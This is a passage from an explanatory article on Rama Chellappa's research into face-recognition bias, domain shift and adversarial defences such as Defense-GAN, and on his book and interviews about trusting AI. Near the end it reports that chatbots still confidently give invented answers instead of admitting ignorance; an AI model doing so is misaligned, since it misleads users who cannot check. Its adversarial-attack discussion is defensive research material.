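*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, reviews NIST's tests and finds fairly small differences between groups in missed matches but very large ones in false matches. Among the ten most accurate systems, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for people born in West Africa than for people born in Eastern Europe, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. In the most extreme comparison, the top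 system falsely matched about one in 15,000 pairs of middle-aged Eastern European men and about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. Some of this may come from mislabelled visa photographs or small samples, and the report cites one company's chief scientist as saying that the company sees a factor of only about 1.5 between racial groups in practice.

The Federation counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face recognition as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin, arrested in 2020 for an assault he did not commit, spent 17 months in jail. The program had suggested him as a match for a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face. The police then steered the victim towards identifying him, which they later admitted was improper. Closing the gap between groups would not have made that image usable or corrected the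 police's conduct. The Federation argues that rules on how people use the technology can reduce such harms sooner than better algorithms can.

The paper also questions whether anyone can build perfectly balanced training data. It gives the example of BUPT-BalancedFace, which has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger. Chellappa's group trained both of its methods for skin tone on this data set, and used its race labels as a stand-in for skin tone because no large data set with skin tone labels existed. For distillation, the group made a crude split into two groups, counting Caucasian and Asian faces as light and African and Indian faces as dark.

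Some companies substantially reduced the ratio between groups within two or three years of their first NIST test, while others made no progress or got worse. The Federation concludes that developers can shrink the differences but can't yet eliminate them, especially with poor images and large databases. Chellappa's position is close to this. In his 2021 lecture, he counted more than 20 ways for bias to enter a system and more than ten measures of fairness, and told designers to expect a trade-off between fairness and performance. The Federation wants governments to encourage or require developers to measure and disclose the gaps they can't close.

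### Linking old data to new

One of Chellappa's 2025 slides is headed "Domain Shift May Kill AI!" His clearest example comes from the 2021 lecture, where he showed microscope images of glomeruli, the tiny filters in the kidney, from two laboratories. The images differed in colour, brightness and texture because the laboratories used different reagents and cut their samples to different thicknesses. A network trained on images from one laboratory did well on further images from it but poorly on images from the other, even though the disease was the same.

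The obvious remedy is to label new images and retrain, but in medicine the labelling takes experts' time. In 2011 Gopalan, Li and Chellappa published a method that needs no labels for the new data. It summarises each data set by a subspace, the set of directions in which its images vary most. It then finds the shortest path that rotates the old subspace into the new one and picks several intermediate subspaces along it. It describes each image by a single list of its projections onto all these subspaces, and trains a classifier on the descriptions of the labelled old images.

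Suppose two numbers describe each image, the old images vary mainly along a horizontal line, and the new ones vary along a line tilted by 60 degrees. The program adds lines at 20 and 40 degrees. An old image 10 units along its own line has projections of 10, 9.4, 7.7 and 5 onto the lines at 0, 20, 40 and 60 degrees. A new image 10 units along its line has projections of 5, 7.7, 9.4 and 10. The two images differ by 5 on the original lines but by only 1.7 on the intermediate ones. The intermediate steps therefore give the classifier features on which old and new images are more alike. A year later, other researchers replaced the handful of steps with a continuous path.

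The method assumes that a smooth change connects the two data sets and preserves the categories, and it needs a collection of new images before it can start. Chellappa's group later used a more direct method for traffic cameras. The labelled video was clean and had a resolution of 1920 × 1080 pixels, while most images from local governments' cameras were 320 × 240, a twenty-seventh as many pixels, often with tearing and compression faults. The group used a generative model to make the labelled images look like the poor ones, then trained vehicle detectors on the altered images. Its long-range face detector, ATDetect, uses the same approach.

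All of these methods require some knowledge of the new conditions. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program may have none to give the developer, and conditions can change after the purchase. Coping with conditions for which there is no data at all is a harder problem, which researchers call domain generalisation. In 2018 Chellappa and two colleagues published a method for it that trains a program on data from several sources so that it can learn from the variation between them. In 2021 he still put domain generalisation first on his list of open problems.

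### Replacing a suspect image

In an adversarial attack, unlike in domain shift, somebody chooses the input to cause an error. The group's best-known defence is Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), designed for use with any image classifier. It relies on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. One, the generator G, turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image. The other is trained to distinguish these images from real ones. After training on unaltered images, the generator produces convincing imitations of them.

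When an image x arrives, the defence doesn't pass it to the classifier. It searches for the list of numbers that makes the generator's output as close as possible to x:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert^2$$

The distance is the sum of the squared differences between pixels. The search starts from ten random lists, improves each in 200 small steps and keeps the best. The classifier then receives G(z*), the generator's nearest image, instead of the original. If somebody has tampered with a picture of a handwritten 7, the nearest image is probably an ordinary 7 without the tampering, which the generator never learned to produce. The remaining distance can also help detect tampering, since the generator should reproduce an untouched image more closely than an altered one.

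On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one classifier read 99.7% of unaltered images correctly. Under attack this fell to 21.7%, and with Defense-GAN it recovered to 98.8%. On small pictures of clothing, the corresponding figures were 93.4%, 10.2% and 87.9%. These tests assumed an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and the defence. The defence did worse against attackers who knew much less, with the same clothing classifier getting only 48% to 59% right. Extra knowledge should never weaken an attacker, so the high figures probably reflected the limits of the tests as well as the strength of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-examined defences accepted at the same conference, and its results, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), show that Defense-GAN was less effective than first reported.

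Samangouei and colleagues also acknowledged that GANs are hard to train, and that a poorly trained one lowers accuracy on both unaltered and altered images. They noted that the number of search steps is hard to set without knowing the attack, because too few give a poor copy and too many start to reproduce the tampering. Longer searches also take more time per image. Digits and clothes on a plain background are far easier to imitate than a street scene.

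For larger scenes the group developed a different defence, called Segment and Complete. It protects object detectors, such as those in driverless cars, against printed or digital patches that cause them to overlook or mislabel objects. The defence locates the patch and blanks it out before the image reaches the detector. In his 2021 lecture Chellappa reported that it withstood patches of various sizes better than earlier defences, with no loss of accuracy on untouched images. The method relies on the patch occupying a limited area, so it offers no obvious help against faint changes spread over a whole image. By 2025 his list of attacks on biometric systems had grown to include deepfakes and presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a false face.

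## His answer to the question "Can we trust AI?"

Chellappa's public case for AI is based on the idea behind this research, that engineers can find and reduce a system's faults. He set it out in *Can We Trust AI?*, published in 2022 shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and repeated it in interviews over the next year. In *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, a Singularity Radio podcast from November 2022, he mentioned Hollywood films about robots taking over as part of the background to the book. He also had more practical worries, such as whether AI works everywhere and whether it makes more mistakes about some groups of people.

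### A book for beginners

The 197-page book draws on his work in medicine, face recognition and driverless vehicles. Its introduction compares how North America, Europe and China have adopted and regulated AI, explains why graphics chips made today's systems possible, and introduces ethics through Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. It also covers more ominous uses, such as predictive policing and social credit scores.

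The physician Mark Huntington (2025), in a review also called *Can We Trust AI?*, recommends the book as a readable introduction for lay people, including doctors, but finds it "a bit dated". He thinks it may be too basic for anyone who knows a little about AI. Readers curious about large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, will find more current sources online. He seems impressed by the medical chapter's account of the Covid pandemic, when many diagnostic and predictive programs failed because their data were mislabelled, unverified or too scarce.

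The book lists four concerns: bias, domain shift, privacy and cyberattacks. Huntington calls these a good place to start and says there are other significant ones, but he doesn't name any. An obvious candidate is language models' tendency to invent answers, which Chellappa was worrying about by the summer of 2023.

### Benefits first, then faults

In AI Decodes the System's *Decoding the Book "Can We Trust AI?"*, a podcast released in January 2023, the host asked Chellappa the question in the book's title, and he gave a qualified yes. He thinks AI does more good than harm, and he usually begins his case with medicine. On the podcast he described a program that reads years of a patient's records and reminds the doctor of things that doctor and patient have both forgotten, such as a tetanus booster due after ten years. His "moonshot" for education was a class with one human teacher and 30 virtual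 ones, because a teacher facing 30 children tends to teach the middle of the class, boring some pupils and losing others.

He was similarly hopeful about work, telling Fore and Suarez (2023), in *Johns Hopkins launches new institute to bring A.I. tech to students*, that people who lose their jobs to AI would have many chances to retrain, some for higher pay. The article supports this with a forecast of 21% growth in jobs for computer and information research scientists. It also reports that copywriters were losing their jobs, and growth in research jobs is little help to them.

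Chellappa next argues that engineers can inspect AI's faults. They can give a program chosen examples, see where it errs and change it. Some bias will remain, and he said in November 2022 that a designer who wants to avoid every error cannot make any decisions. He would rather tell users how much bias is left and let them decide what to do with the output.

He also warned against misjudging the cause of a fault. *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study of commercial programs that guess gender, used photographs of politicians from Africa and Europe. In the January podcast, Chellappa mentioned work on this by Pietro Perona of Caltech and suggested that hair may have contributed to the programs' errors, since many of the people in the photographs wore it short. If he is right, adding more dark-skinned faces to the training data might not be enough to fix the problem.

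### The umpire and the doctor

Chellappa's favourite illustration of how people and AI should work together comes from cricket. Players can now ask for a review of an umpire's decision, in which cameras track the ball's path and a microphone picks up whether it touched the bat. Chellappa likes that this helps umpires, who can miss a faint sound in a noisy ground. But the review can also overturn the umpire's decision. He thinks "humans have to be the final arbiter", so he would not give AI that power over an experienced professional.

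In medicine, Chellappa imagines a patient, a doctor and an AI in the same room. The patient trusts the doctor's training but may well ask why the AI's recommendation differs. The doctor then has to explain the disagreement and take responsibility for the decision. Chellappa told Fore and Suarez in August 2023 that he would not be surprised to see AI working in patients' rooms in the coming years, much like a physician's assistant.

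The 2018 study of forensic examiners gives this idea some support, since an examiner paired with the algorithm did better than either alone. However, the study averaged their two scores, so nobody had the final say. An examiner who can overrule the algorithm may lose part of the benefit by ignoring the algorithm when it is right.

People can also defer too much to AI. The police who arrested Christopher Gatlin had the final decision, but they built a case around the program's suggestion instead of checking it. Giving a person the final decision is a safeguard only if that person has the time, evidence and willingness to disagree with the program.

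### Labels and rules

Chellappa wants developers to say where their systems fail, and he compares this with the warnings on medicines. Nobody can test a drug on all eight billion people, so the manufacturer tests it as well as it can and lists the side effects and the patients who should avoid it. He said in November 2022 that he might likewise tell customers not to use his vehicle detector in the rain. If it fails in some other way, somebody must take it back, fix it and release it again. In January 2023 he added that developers should disclose how they collected their training data and how they tested the result.

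The rain example works because a driver can see the rain, but many of the conditions that make a deep network fail are much harder to recognise. A hospital may not know that its tissue samples differ from those in the training data, and someone asking a chatbot about an obscure drug can't tell that it doesn't handle such questions well. Updates are another difficulty, since a warning describes the version the developer tested. Chellappa admitted that he had grown wary of installing updates on his own computer because they sometimes break something else.

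When asked on Singularity Radio about regulation, he argued for different rules in different sectors. He wants the US Food and Drug Administration to evaluate medical AI as rigorously as it does drugs, with staff who understand software. He said cars need to be certified as safe to drive. He thought a single rule for all AI, such as "it should work everywhere", would be too vague to apply, and he feared that cautious general rules would push developers towards very simple products and lose much of AI's benefit.

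He was less definite about who should do the checking. When the host asked about accountability, he cited the Boeing 737 Max, which regulators grounded after fatal crashes. As he remembered it, the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing do some of its own certification, and he said only that people would have to look at whether this was right. He was clearer that when a company tells the Navy or the Air Force that its system is intelligent, someone on the military side needs the expertise to test the claim.

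Chellappa sat on the National Academies committee that wrote a 2023 report on testing AI for the US Air Force. The committee examined whether the Air Force could test AI systems rigorously, under the conditions in which it would use them and against realistic threats. The report's findings are the whole committee's, so they can't be read as his personal views.

Chellappa has also seen how hard it is to turn such ideas into law. He served on a panel set up by a Maryland state senator to draft rules for face recognition. Its members included police chiefs, the American Civil Liberties Union and prosecutors' representatives. They agreed on a bill, but by January 2023 it had failed to pass. Chellappa thought it stalled over whether anyone would be allowed to audit police use of the technology. That is awkward for his general argument, which depends on someone being able to make such checks.

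### "What are you comparing with?"

Chellappa seems to care most about the last step. When people object that AI makes mistakes, he asks what they are comparing it with. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, yet a driverless car that hits a lamppost makes the news. He recalled working in the 1990s on a study for transport officials that filmed drivers from the dashboard and found that they looked at the road only about 20% of the time.

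This is a fair point about standards. If a machine causes fewer deaths than the people it replaces, rejecting it because it isn't perfect means more people die. But the comparison should cover the same task under the same conditions and count all the serious errors on both sides. It should also account for scale, because copies of a single program can repeat the same error at thousands of firms, while a biased recruiter affects the people who apply to one.

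Chellappa goes further and says that AI's bias can be measured while human bias cannot. His own work shows that this is an overstatement. The 2018 study scored people and algorithms on the same test, and researchers could measure human bias by giving people faces from different groups and comparing their error rates. The algorithm's real advantage is that researchers can test it many more times and then alter it. They can't directly adjust an examiner's judgment, or have the examiner retake the test with no memory of the first attempt.

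### Can anyone probe a chatbot?

In November 2022 Chellappa explained this advantage by saying that an algorithm given the same input again "cannot give a different output," while a person's decision may depend on mood. This is essentially right for the face recognition systems he built. Engineers can check the systems' scores against the correct answers for millions of pairs of images.

Chatbots usually work differently. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The program picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A different word early on can lead to a different answer, so asking the same question twice may produce one correct reply and one false one. Developers can set the program to always take the most probable word, which removes most of this variation, but rewording the question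 slightly can still change the answer.

Testing therefore takes many more attempts. If a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question with probability p, the chance of seeing that answer at least once in n independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If p, the chance that one attempt reveals the problem, is 1%, then 100 attempts have a 63% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance takes 299 attempts. These figures are for one question, and users can ask any number of others. Somebody also has to judge whether each answer is true, which is much slower than checking whether two photographs show the same person.

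In the January podcast, the host asked Chellappa how he would explain AI to a two-year-old. He suggested letting her talk to ChatGPT and pointed out that, unlike a CD, it would not do the same thing every time. He also said that people can work out which biases to look for in face recognition, but that this is hard for AI in general.

Chellappa was even more candid in a Reddit question-and-answer session in late July 2023, which the site Best of AMA reproduces. Asked whether AI that reads medical images might "hallucinate" a tumour, the way chatbots invent facts, he answered that generative models can do this, and that researchers have a better idea of how often it happens in simple linear models. The models behind ChatGPT, he said, are so complex that it is difficult to predict how often they will invent things, or how badly. In another answer, he recommended constant monitoring and Ronald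 Reagan's motto "Trust but Verify".

So part of the argument also holds for chatbots. Engineers can ask a chatbot the same question 299 times, which nobody could do with a doctor, and estimate how often it gets that question wrong. They have much less reason to believe that their questions cover what users will ask. Chellappa's confidence is much better justified for a program with one narrow task than for one that people use for almost anything.

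### Surveillance

The host of Singularity Radio also asked whether he worried about governments and companies using face recognition and psychological profiles against the public. Chellappa said he was definitely concerned, but then spoke mainly about unequal accuracy. He discussed the results of *Gender Shades*, the bias his group had found in its own system and the group's methods for reducing it. This did not address the worry, because a system that recognises everyone equally well would be more useful to a government that wants to identify everyone at a protest.

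Two months later, discussing privacy, Chellappa said he wanted developers to be open about where they got the faces in their training data. He noted that companies that had collected faces from the web without consent were running into legal trouble. There was still no federal law on face recognition, he said, and cities were making their own decisions. Most of his advice, though, was for individuals, who he said should be careful about what they share. He doesn't post his dancing on TikTok, for example. He compared sharing data to giving a supermarket a telephone number in return for cheaper strawberries, a trade the customer fully understands. His advice works less well for faces, because a camera can record people who walk past it even if they haven't chosen to share anything.

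### AGI and alignment

Chellappa has said little about the larger risks that worry some AI researchers. In the Reddit session, someone asked about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend) and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. He replied that he was "not qualified to comment on ai alignment" and that "we are not anywhere near achieving agi". Another questioner asked whether AI might change geopolitics as the atomic bomb had. "Too early to tell," Chellappa wrote, adding that AI could do a lot of good but that people could also misuse it.

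In an interview with his university the same year, he said runaway AI was mostly a Hollywood idea, but acknowledged that some serious researchers find it credible.

Chellappa gave his fullest answer on AGI in November 2022, when he compared it to a fully driverless car. He said engineers may never build a car that drives itself everywhere, but their attempts have produced lane warnings, reversing cameras and automatic braking. He thought AGI was likewise a good goal, because getting even 90% of the way there would help people a great deal. He doubted that machines would soon have the common sense that evolution has given humans, and called himself "a pragmatic person" who has to build algorithms.

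His career helps explain this attitude, since he has watched several waves of excitement about AI pass and has good reason to discount the next one. When he took his first AI course in 1978, the field was in one of its "winters", periods of disappointment after early systems fell short of their promise. Hopkins at Home's *Artificial Intelligence*, the undated announcement of a public talk he gave with the screenwriter Gary Whitta, describes five decades of overpromising and underdelivering.

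But these arguments are about how far away AGI is. Chellappa has not argued that AGI would be safe if somebody built it, and the comparison with cars doesn't address that question, because a lane warning that works nearly as well as hoped is still useful. Bias, domain shift and adversarial attacks can all make a system fail at the task its developers set. Alignment also concerns systems that are very good at pursuing the wrong goal. He has said he is not an expert on that problem, and his qualified yes does not address it.

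### How his judgements have held up

Although AI has changed a great deal, none of Chellappa's known statements from 2024 to 2026 revises this position. In January 2024 he talked to The Daily Record about research, talent and jobs. The abstract of a 2025 lecture of his mentions large language models among AI's showpieces and adds privacy and explainability to his usual list of weaknesses. His 2025 talk at the University of Arizona and the one the IEEE lists for 2027 have the same theme.

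The book describes AI as closer in intellect to "a curious toddler" than to "a silver-haired genius planning world domination". Huntington, writing a little over a year after ChatGPT appeared, thought this still apt, though he remarked that anyone who has raised toddlers knows how much they can destroy. The comparison is no longer apt as a description of AI's intellect, though greater ability is not evidence that AI plans world domination. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal.

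Chellappa's doubts about driverless cars have held up better. In 2022 he questioned whether a fully automated car would ever work everywhere, and in January 2023 he expected automated cars and human drivers to share the roads. Both views still look reasonable. Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, now carries passengers in several American cities, and it reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same areas. Chellappa had asked for this kind of comparison with people. He had also repeated the common view that freeways would be easier to automate than cities, at least for trucks, but Waymo's public service began on city streets and added freeways later.

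His worry about invented answers was justified. Chatbots have become far more capable since 2023, but they still sometimes give a false answer confidently instead of admitting they don't know. A user who can't check the answer has little way to tell when this happens.
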